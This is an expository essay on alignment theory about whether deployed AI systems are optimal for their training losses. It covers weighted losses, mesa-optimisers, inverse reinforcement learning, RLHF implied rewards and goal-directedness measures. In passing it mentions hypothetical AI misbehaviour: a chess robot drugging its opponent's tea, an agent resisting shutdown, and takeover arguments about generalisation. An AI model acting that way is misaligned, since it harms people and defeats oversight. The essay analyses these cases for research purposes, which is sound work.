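# Loss functions and whether deployed agents are optimal for them

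## What it means for an agent to be optimal for a loss

A loss function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, where a lower number is better. Developers of machine-learning systems choose a loss function, and a training procedure then adjusts the system so that its average loss falls. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers usually use a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

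Loss functions are important in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. This is partly because a developer can read a loss function, which is often a single line, but nobody can tell how a large neural network will behave by reading its millions or billions of internal numbers. If the finished system did whatever is best by its loss, people could work out its behaviour from the loss, or the loss from its behaviour. Many arguments about alignment rely on this assumption without stating it. Whether it is true depends on what "best by its loss" means, and some meanings make it a much stronger claim than others.

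### A program that reads X-rays

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) studies CheXNeXt, a neural network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, on 112,120 X-rays, about 1.27% of which are labeled as showing pneumonia. The network's original developers weighted the loss so that errors on pneumonia images counted about 99 times as much as errors on the rest. In a simplified version, the program either flags an image or clears it, and the loss is 99 for a missed pneumonia, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct call.

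A strategy, or policy, is the agent's full mapping from what it observes to what it does, which here is a verdict for every possible image. The deployed strategy is the one in use after training or design ends. Its expected loss is the average loss over the mix of cases it is used on. Suppose 127 out of 10,000 images show pneumonia. A strategy that clears everybody has a loss of 99 for each of the 127 missed cases, which totals 12,573, or 1.26 per image. A strategy that flags everybody has a loss of 1 for each false alarm, which totals 9,873, or 0.99 per image. Flagging everybody is therefore better by this loss, even though it gives the wrong verdict on more than 98% of the images and clearing everybody is right on nearly all of them. A hypothetical trained program that catches 100 of the 127 cases and raises 1,500 false alarms has a loss of 27 × 99 + 1,500 = 4,173, or 0.42 per image.

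Regret is the expected loss of a strategy minus that of the best strategy in a stated comparison set. If the set contains only these three strategies, the trained program has a regret of zero. Adding a perfect reader of X-rays to the set raises the same program's regret to 0.42.

Whether an agent is optimal also depends on the mix of cases. The training distribution is the mix of situations met in training, and the deployment distribution is the mix met in use. Suppose a clinic runs the program on job applicants, of whom 0.5% have pneumonia. The average loss per image is now about 0.50 for clearing everybody and 1.00 for flagging everybody, so clearing everybody has become the better of the two crude strategies under the same loss function. A claim that an agent is optimal for a loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a distribution and a comparison set.

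The real CheXNeXt gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 where the simplified program gives a verdict. Its loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the confidence it placed on the true answer, multiplied by the weight for that kind of case, so the loss rises without limit as the program nears certainty in the wrong answer. Caplin and colleagues work out the score that minimises this loss. If the image supports a probability γ of pneumonia, and the loss puts weight β on pneumonia cases and 1 − β on the others, the best score is

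$$a_\beta(\gamma) = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

With equal weights (β = 0.5), the best score is γ. Statisticians call such a loss proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. With β = 0.99, the best score for an image that carries no information beyond the base rate of 1.27% is about 0.56. A doctor who took that score for a probability would be badly misled, even though it minimises the expected loss. A system that behaves strangely may therefore still be minimising some loss.

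### Three claims that come apart

Someone who says that an AI system "minimises its loss" may mean that it is optimal for its training loss, meaning that no available strategy has a lower expected loss under the loss its developers trained it on. They may instead mean that the system is optimal for some loss, which means that the observed strategy is the best available for at least one loss in a stated class. Or they may mean that the system pursues a loss internally, which means that it represents an objective and selects actions by how well they serve it.

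*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the objective that people or procedures have optimised a system for and the objective, if any, that the system itself optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap, the paper's example, doesn't meet this definition. It keeps water in the bottle very well because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching.

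According to *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), a thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule ("if temperature is below the command, start heating") or by a goal (keep the temperature close to the command). The goal description makes the thermostat roughly optimal for a loss that measures distance from the set temperature, at least among devices that can only turn a boiler on and off. But the thermostat works by a switch and doesn't compare actions. Its owner may also care about a different loss. If that loss includes the fuel bill, the thermostat does badly on it by heating an empty house all winter. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that the same mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the inner workings alone don't determine whether the loss concerns temperature.

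Chess pulls the claims apart in both directions. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through continuations and scores positions with an explicit evaluation function, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains. That is internal pursuit on nearly anybody's definition. It does not make play optimal. In a test that *Chess AI* (2021) reports, Leela Chess Zero, which joins a neural network to a search procedure, examined 60 million positions arising from a puzzle and still missed a forced checkmate. It had spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move. (Stockfish did find the mate, after about 500 million positions.)

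Endgame tablebases, which cover every chess position with at most a handful of pieces, are the reverse case. Their builders fill them in by working backward from finished games. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that a program playing from such a table plays perfectly by looking up the answer. In the positions the table covers, the program's strategy has zero regret against every possible strategy. Yet the program doesn't compare moves when it plays, because the builders did all the optimising when they computed the table.

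Leela's neural network on its own is harder to classify. A bot that uses only the network, without outside search, has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess. Orseau and colleagues point out that the mechanical description of a similar Go-playing network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. The same is true of Leela's network, but this doesn't settle whether the network looks ahead or has merely stored an enormous number of good reactions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network's internals and reports mechanisms of look-ahead. The tablebase shows that playing strength could not have established that the network looks ahead. Look-ahead is also only part of internal pursuit, which requires an objective for the look-ahead to serve.

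The phrase "its training loss" is ambiguous for a language model, because developers train the model in stages. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes training first on predicting text, then on a reward model built from human feedback, then on safety examples. Each stage has its own objective, with penalties for moving too far from the result of the previous stage. A finished chatbot is unlikely to be optimal for text prediction, since the later stages deliberately changed it, and it is also unlikely to be optimal for the later rewards alone. Whatever it writes is still optimal for some loss, such as the trivial one that is 0 for the words it produces and 1 for any others. Whether it pursues an objective internally is a separate empirical question, and researchers disagree about how far such models are agents.

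### The assumption in formal terms

Maier and colleagues give the strongest version of the optimality claim a name, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and write it as

$$f_{\hat\theta} \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\infty} \mathcal{L}(f).$$

Here $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the trained model, and $\hat\theta$ is its final parameters. $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected loss over the population of cases the model will meet after deployment, and $\mathcal{F}_\infty$ is the set of all functions from inputs to outputs. The formula means that no function has a lower expected loss on that population than the trained model.

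What developers set their training procedure to do is different on each count:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \tilde{\mathcal{E}}(f_\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(f_\theta).$$

The average loss $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ is taken over training data, not the real population. The term $\Omega$, with weight $\lambda$, is a penalty that favours simpler or better-behaved models. The search covers only $\Theta$, the settings the architecture allows. Maier and colleagues grant that the assumption would hold if capacity and computing power were unlimited, the training distribution were identical to the real one, and the penalty shrank away. They conclude that it almost surely fails otherwise, because limited capacity, a mismatched training distribution and limited computing power each add some error.

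That conclusion seems right, though one of their illustrations is loose. They infer from the failure that computer vision systems must misclassify some images. But even the best possible reader of X-rays would misread some, because some images are ambiguous. An error shows that a system is suboptimal only if the image contained enough information to do better.

In its everyday form the belief is vaguer and more forgiving. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, the working-paper version of their study, call it the "folk theory of machine learning": an algorithm learns optimally to minimise the loss function used in training. As they model it, the algorithm picks the best option from a feasible set of ways to learn. Nobody who holds this view has to believe that CheXNeXt outdoes every conceivable function. The two formulations differ in the comparison set, and a good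 deal hangs on that. Write the regret of a strategy $f$ against a comparison set $C$ as

$$R_C(f) = \mathcal{L}(f) - \min_{g \in C} \mathcal{L}(g).$$

If $C$ contains all functions, zero regret means the X-ray program uses all the information in each image that bears on pneumonia. If $C$ contains only the functions the architecture can express, a very poor program can have zero regret. For example, a program that can only apply a threshold to the image's average brightness has zero regret in its class when it uses the best threshold, but it still misses patients. $C$ can also be the set of strategies that training could reach, which excludes functions that the network could express but no realistic training run would find.

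This last set needs an independent description. If it contains only the strategy that the actual training run produced, every trained system is optimal by definition and the claim has no content. Caplin and colleagues fill the set with observable alternatives, the models that the same procedure produces with other losses, so they can test the folk theory experimentally.

### "As if" and "as is"

The same three researchers took their method from economics, where a person's loss function can't be observed directly. The method, called revealed preference, involves inferring what an agent ranks higher from what it chooses when alternatives are available. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. If the same shopper later buys the other basket while the first is still affordable, no stable strict ranking can explain both purchases.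 The weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to Samuelson's 1938 work, rules out such direct reversals. The generalised axiom, from work by Afriat in 1967 and Varian in 1982, extends the idea to cycles across several choices.

The inference works only if the economist knows what else the shopper could have bought, which can be worked out from prices and income. Caplin and colleagues observe that experimenters know a trained network's loss and can change it at will, but have no equivalent of prices and income to show which other strategies were available to the network.

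An agent that passes such a test can be described "as if" it were choosing the best available option by a certain loss. An "as is" description gives the agent's actual workings. Caplin and colleagues prefer the "as if" approach for modern networks because the whole system is too complex to analyse, even where engineers understand every component. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) illustrate the contrast with a robot whose motion an observer can explain either by hypothetical gears and control circuits, or by a goal (reaching an apple) and beliefs about where the apple is. They stress that these are two explanations of the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses.

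On their account, the observer attributes a goal and beliefs to the agent together, and several combinations may fit its behavior equally well. The X-ray program that flags everybody fits a loss that penalizes misses very heavily, combined with the correct belief that pneumonia is rare. It also fits a loss that penalizes both errors equally, combined with the mistaken belief that most patients are ill. A hospital manager would want to know which combination is right, since the remedies differ, but can't tell from the program's verdicts alone.

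Some proposals require more than a fit to observed behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a system as an agent only when it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A finished thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a boiler will still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so by itself it fails this test. A chess program that uses search would change its play if it were given different rules for how the pieces move. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and considers how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal before considering which goal. Both tests use more evidence than a record of past choices, but neither establishes that the goal is the training loss.

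### From loss to behaviour and back

The alignment arguments that depend on optimality assume that a deployed system's strategy is optimal for some loss. In the forward direction, the argument starts from the loss that developers gave the system. If the deployed strategy is optimal for that loss and is harmful, then the loss was a bad one. People also use this assumption to predict that a system trained on a proposed loss will do harm, because the best strategy by that loss would be harmful. In the backward direction, an observer watches the system's behaviour, assumes that it is optimal for some loss, infers that loss and uses it to forecast what the system will do elsewhere.

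Hubinger's essay *clarifying inner alignment terminology* makes the optimality premise explicit. It calls an objective "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes an earlier wording that also considers all models that perform optimally by the loss. This is fine as a definition, since it sorts losses by what their optima would be like, whether or not training finds one. But a writer who moves from "the optimum of this loss is harmful" to "the system we train on this loss will be harmful" is also assuming that training finds an optimum.

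Readers of the essay found problems even before that move. One objected that a model could get a perfect score on any finite set of data by memorising the answers, which is hardly what anyone means by an aligned model. Hubinger replied that he meant the best answer on every input the model is ever given, including in deployment, so the claim again depends on the real population of inputs. Another reader imagined a weak robot that tries to beat him at chess by making good moves, and a stronger one with the same objective that works out how to drug his tea. A robot that is optimal among strategies that only move chess pieces is harmless, and the danger comes from being optimal over a wider set. A forecast of harm therefore has to state which set of strategies the real robot is optimal over.

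When an agent is not optimal for its loss, it is also harder to tell whether the loss is at fault for the agent's mistakes. Suppose doctors find that the deployed X-ray program misses too many cases. If its strategy is optimal for the training loss on the patients it now sees, the loss must undervalue misses, and the developers should raise their weight. If it is not optimal, the loss may be fine, and the cause may be that the training data had too few examples of pneumonia or that the hospital's patients differ from those in the data. Both kinds of fault can also occur together. Maier and colleagues argue that a loss would fail to capture what developers want even if training satisfied it perfectly.

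Hubinger and colleagues give an example of the backward direction. An agent learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door, and in training every door is red. Perfect behaviour in those mazes is optimal for both "reach a door" and "reach something red". The two objectives require different actions if the agent is placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An observer could not have told which actions to expect, however long they watched the agent in the training mazes, even if they also knew the true reward.

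Some arguments about AI risk have a different structure. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes them, at their most basic, as predictions about generalisation, namely that if a highly capable AI behaves one way during training, it will behave in some disturbing way once deployed. Such an argument needs evidence about how behaviour carries over from training to new situations, and it could be sound even if the system is far from optimal for the loss its developers chose.

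## Why some loss fits almost any behaviour

Almost any behaviour is optimal for some loss, because people can always write down a loss that fits once they have seen what the system does. But a loss made this way does not help predict what the system will do next. The claim that an agent is optimal for some loss is informative only if the observer restricts which losses are allowed and which beliefs and mistakes the agent might have.

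### A loss written after the fact

Take any strategy π that picks one action, π(s), in each situation s, and define the loss

$$\ell_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The strategy π has zero loss everywhere. Any strategy that acts differently in a situation that can arise has a positive expected loss, so π is the only optimal one. This works for both a champion chess program and a broken one that resigns on its first move.

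The trivial loss is a valid construction, but it only restates the system's strategy in different notation. An observer who has watched the system in 1,000 situations can't write down the loss for situation 1,001 without already knowing what the system will do there, which is what the loss was supposed to predict. A loss of 0 for every action in every situation also fits any strategy, but it rules out no behaviour.

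Some loss fits almost any behaviour, so an argument that a system will be dangerous because it minimises a loss needs a premise about the kind of loss. For example, a program that shuts down whenever its operator asks is optimal for a loss that is 0 if it shuts down when asked and 1 if it resists. Predicting that a system will resist shutdown requires a further premise, such as that its loss depends only on a later outcome, which it can't bring about once it is off. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids self-defeating choices acts as if it maximised expected utility. Predicting what the agent will do from these arguments requires a similar premise.

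### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make an observed strategy optimal when the agent's world has finitely many states. In each state the agent picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. Rewards attach to states, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. Write P* for the table of transition probabilities under the observed strategy, P_a for the table under some other action a, and R for the list of rewards. The strategy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

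$$(P^{*}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P^{*})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The product $(I-\gamma P^{*})^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it keeps acting as observed. The inequality requires that in every state the observed action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. If R is the same number in every state, all states are equally valuable, so the left side is zero and every strategy is optimal.

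Less extreme rewards can also fit the same behaviour but lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose a robot in a building with rooms A, B and C can move from any room to any other, or stay where it is, and it always goes to C and stays there. The inequality then only requires that C's reward be at least as high as A's and B's. Rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C satisfy this, and so do 0.9, 0 and 1, so the robot's trips to C can't show which of these rewards it has. If someone locks C, a robot with the first set of rewards will go to B and a robot with the second will go to A.

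Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and suggest choosing the reward that favours the observed strategy over the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule makes A and B equally bad when rewards are confined to a fixed range. It is a reasonable tie-breaker, but the robot's behaviour doesn't show that it is indifferent between A and B.

An experimenter can resolve the ambiguity about A and B by locking C and watching what the robot does. Other ambiguities remain after every such experiment. Suppose the robot receives a bonus whenever it enters room B and loses the same bonus, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. Theorists call such a term potential shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) cites a 1999 result that adding terms of this form leaves the optimal strategies unchanged in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability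 in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if an agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions, its behaviour determines its reward only up to changes that preserve which actions are optimal. Ambiguity from shaping doesn't affect forecasts of what an optimal agent will do, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same prediction. The ambiguity about A and B does matter, because a forecaster may have to predict what the robot will do with C locked before anyone has tried locking it.

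### Beliefs and costs

The robot in the example knows which room it is in. Most agents act on uncertain evidence, so an observer has to infer what they believe as well as what they want.

Consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient. Let p be her probability that the patient is ill, c_FP the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of leaving an ill one untreated (a false negative). Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of p·c_FN. She does best to treat when

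$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} .$$

An observer sees only the test results and the doctor's decisions. Suppose the doctor treats everyone with a test reading of 7 or above. She may believe that a patient with a reading of 7 has a 10% chance of being ill, and consider a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so that she treats when the chance of illness is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Or she may believe that the chance is 50% and consider the two errors equally bad, which makes her threshold for treatment 50%.

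The two accounts agree about every patient, and Bayes' rule shows why. The odds of illness after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the reading is among ill people than among healthy ones. The doctor therefore treats when

$$\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}\times\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 1 .$$

Prior odds and the relative weight of the two errors affect decisions only through their product, so even unlimited observations of decisions can identify only that product. Suppose a test reading of 7 is nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. A doctor who starts from odds of illness of 1 to 81 (about 1.2%) and weights a missed illness nine times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment will begin treating at that reading. So will a doctor who starts from odds of 1 to 9 (10%) and weights the two errors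 equally.

The two doctors start to behave differently once they learn that 1.2% of patients are actually ill. The one who weights misses heavily carries on as before, but the one who had overestimated the disease's prevalence now needs evidence nine times as strong before she treats anybody. As with the X-ray program, the remedy depends on which explanation is right, and finding out requires some independent access to the agent's beliefs. Researchers have tried to get this from language models by asking them for probabilities.

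### Mistakes and aims

Both doctors compare their expected costs correctly. The observer's task is harder if the agent may also reason badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, whatever procedure turns the reward into a strategy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting strategy, π = p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

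Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward, because for any strategy and any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the strategy and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about an assistant that tries to serve the person it observes without knowing that person's reward. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

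The obvious reply is that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and consider three silly explanations of a strategy π:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward;
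- the negative of that reward, with a planner that grabs the lowest.

Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces π, whether the explanation is sensible or silly. A few extra lines therefore turn a program that outputs the explanation into one that outputs π, so no explanation can be much shorter than π. Given π, each silly explanation takes only a few more lines to write down. All three are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

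A preference for simple descriptions also cannot determine the sign of the reward. Given a sensible planner and reward, someone can reverse the reward and instruct the planner to reverse it back before use. The resulting strategy is identical, and the description is barely longer. For example, a grandmaster who wants to win and plays well behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and reliably chooses the worst moves for losing.

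The proof shows that the silly explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one, so simplicity alone won't recover an agent's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is much more complex than the silly ones, partly because a full account of human bias would contain many numbers. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a complete planner would have to specify the size of that effect separately for chocolate and for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that one person's opinion can change after an argument. These reasons are qualitative, and the theorem itself depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be a single symbol.

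Yet people constantly infer one another's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or competence that observation can't supply. Their theorem concerns inference from behaviour, but a programmer can also inspect a program's code. Anyone who reads Stockfish's code can see that it chooses moves with better evaluations, which rules out the explanation that it is trying to lose, but a large neural network has no such readable code.

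### The reward that any language model maximises

Even when the planner is known perfectly, as with language models, it is compatible with almost any strategy, so this trouble doesn't come only from not knowing the planner.

The reward stage of a chatbot's training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's model, called the reference model. For a prompt x and possible replies y, the quantity to maximise is

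$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} .$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise J, so the quantity r − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all replies to the same prompt. Solving for π gives

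$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now run this backward. Pick any model π that gives positive probability to exactly the replies that π_ref does, and define the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+c(x),$$

where c(x) is any number for each prompt. With this reward, the score J of a rival model π′ comes to c(x) minus β times the divergence of π′ from π. The highest possible score is c(x), and only π itself reaches it. So every model with the same set of possible replies is exactly optimal for some reward under this penalty. That includes a model whose training crashed halfway.

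Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the finished model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The implied rewards are 0.1 × log(1.6) ≈ 0.047 and 0.1 × log(0.4) ≈ −0.092, a gap of about 0.139. If the developers had trained on a reward of 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second, the optimal model would give the first reply a probability above 99.99%. The finished model would then have a regret of about 0.15 under the developers' objective, but zero under the objective with the implied reward.

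The implied reward also depends on the reference model. If the reference probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, the same finished model would imply a reward about 0.081 higher for the second reply, even though the model gives the first one 80% of the time, because training would have moved it toward the second. Changing β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the difference in implied reward between any two replies to the same prompt by ten. Because c(x) is arbitrary, implied rewards can't be compared across prompts.

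The same thing happens in longer sequences of decisions. Theorists often study agents that receive a bonus for randomness (entropy), which amounts to a penalty for moving away from a reference that treats all actions alike. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that any strategy which gives every action a positive probability is optimal for such an agent under some reward. There is exactly one such reward for each choice of how valuable the states are, and that choice is free. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the whole family of rewards:

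$$R_f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma\,Pf(s,a).$$

Here λ is the size of the bonus, f is any function of the state, and Pf(s, a) is the expected value of f in the next state. With a single reply there is no next state, and f corresponds to c(x). Adding β log π_ref to the reward accounts for the reference model.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to other strongly convex penalties and notes that an agent's behaviour shows how much better its best action is only if the agent randomises in the assumed way. If it always takes its best action, we can learn only which action that is. We can infer a gap of 0.139 from the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 if we know β and the reference model and have independent reason to think that the model optimises this objective. The probabilities themselves aren't evidence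 that it does, since any others would have fitted too.

### Kalman's question

The claim that an agent is optimal for some loss becomes falsifiable once the class of losses is fixed in advance. The engineer Rudolf Kalman did this in a 1964 paper on when a linear control system is optimal.

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target. Left alone, it drifts away at a rate proportional to the distance, and a controller pushes back with a force u:

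$$x' = ax+u,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad a>0 .$$

x′ is the rate of change of x, and k is the controller's gain, or how hard it pushes for a given error. The error shrinks whenever k is larger than a. We consider only losses that add up qx² + ru² over time, where q ≥ 0 is the weight on error and r > 0 is the weight on effort. Which gains are optimal for some loss of this form?

Write Px² for the lowest future cost attainable from x. At the optimum, the cost being paid now and the change in future cost cancel out:

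$$0=\min_u\left[qx^2+ru^2+2Px(ax+u)\right].$$

The best u is −(P/r)x, so k = P/r. Substituting this back gives q + 2aP − P²/r = 0, and therefore

$$q=r(k^2-2ak).$$

When a = 1, a gain of 3 gives q = 3r, so that controller is optimal for a loss that weights error three times as heavily as effort. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the system, but it gives q = −0.75r, which would reward error, so no loss in the class makes that controller optimal.

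Adding up the error and the effort shows what is wrong with it. If x starts at 1, total squared error is 1/(2(k − 1)) and total squared effort is k²/(2(k − 1)):

| Gain k | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The controller with gain 1.5 corrects errors so slowly that it uses more total effort than the controller with gain 2 and also has twice the error. It is therefore the worse choice for anyone who wants to reduce both error and effort, whatever their relative weights. This is a real finding about the controller, and it was possible only because the class excluded losses designed to make a gain of 1.5 optimal.

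These controllers become optimal if the class is enlarged slightly to allow losses that include a product of x and u. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear controller of this kind is optimal for some quadratic loss in the larger class. For the feeble controller, one such loss is (u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x². It is zero exactly when u = −1.5x, so it is the trivial loss in quadratic form.

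Kalman's restriction still leaves ambiguity in larger systems. In *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) set out a test for systems with many variables that change in discrete time steps. A computer searches for cost matrices that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. If none exist, the controller isn't optimal for any cost in the class. If some exist, there may be several that differ by more than scale.

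The restriction is also useful in practice. Palan and colleagues tried to learn controllers from an expert's noisy demonstrations. In a simulated system with four state variables, plain imitation sometimes produced controllers with infinite loss, but imitation that allowed only controllers optimal for some quadratic loss never did. The restriction was guaranteed to be correct because they had generated those demonstrations from an optimal controller plus noise. We have no such guarantee in advance that an AI system's loss belongs to a convenient class.

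### Predicting better than a description without goals

Another way to give the claim content is to require that the loss help predict behaviour. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is worth taking when it predicts better than the alternatives. As Orseau and colleagues note, a falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, but Newton's laws give the path directly.

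Orseau and colleagues calculated this comparison for a triangle moving around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The "device" hypothesis covers tables of reflexes, which set each move based on the last move and what is directly ahead. The "agent" hypothesis covers movers that take the shortest route to one of the balloons. Both hypotheses allow for some error. Each starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated on the observed path using Bayes' rule.

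For a triangle that runs in circles for 25 steps, the calculation gives odds of hundreds of millions to one that it is a device. For one that goes straight to the magenta balloon, it gives odds of about 940 to one that it is an agent. A third triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds are still nearly 100,000 to one in favour of an agent. Its regret is large, but the goal predicts its path much better than any table of reflexes does. An observer can therefore have good evidence that an agent pursues a goal even if the agent is not optimal for it.

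Whether Orseau and colleagues' calculation favours an agent or a device depends on which goals and reflexes the observer includes. For a path that leads toward one balloon and then turns off to another, it overwhelmingly favours an agent if agents may change their goal on the way, and a device if they may not. It classifies a triangle that follows the walls as a device, but the only goals included were balloons, so "stay near the walls" was not considered.

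Counting all possible programs as devices, with shorter ones more probable, doesn't help either, because a program that contains a goal and a planner is then a device too. The device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the length of a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument relies on the same fact. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, but this may favour the agent hypothesis too much, because the time it spends planning isn't penalised. They compensate by penalising complex goals more heavily. An observer has to choose these penalties, and the behaviour doesn't determine which ones are right.

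*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a reward by another name) to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises that function predicts it well. The calculation starts by finding, for every level of expected utility an agent could attain, the most random strategy that attains exactly that level. These strategies represent agents of every degree of competence, with no further assumptions about how they behave. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes from whichever of them predicts the observed strategy π best:

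$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{m}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi^{m}(D\,|\,\mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big].$$

D ranges over the agent's decisions, Pa_D is what the agent observes before each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The last term subtracts the accuracy of a blind guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns that move a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50. Assigning each direction a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it. The measure shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's movements relative to the cheese are accidental, and an observer has to check separately whether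 it moves toward the cheese or away from it.

A goal-directedness score does not track optimality. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests its score on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, where the agent gets a reward for standing on a goal square. As the goal grew from one square to four, the optimal strategy's score for the actual reward fell, because many other strategies also did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. When the score was calculated for the best-fitting utility function instead, it stayed high. The optimal strategy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the strategy of an agent that cared only about those squares. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting function was the agent's reward would have inferred a narrower goal than the actual one.

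The paper excludes the trivial loss by measuring goals over variables other than the agent's own actions, such as its position on the grid. If actions were included and the class of utility functions were rich enough, every deterministic strategy would get the highest possible score. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so scoring a chatbot's goals over its own text would show very little. Somebody has to decide which effects of the text to measure instead, and if they miss the variable the system is steering, its score may be misleadingly low. Scores may also change in new situations, which are the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

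MEG also uses a weak baseline, because it compares a goal with random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with a rule. A clockwork toy that always turns toward the light could therefore score as highly as an animal that wants to be warm. A theorem in the paper also shows that if a decision affects next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the agent appears at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's outcome as toward next week's. In such cases the score can't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

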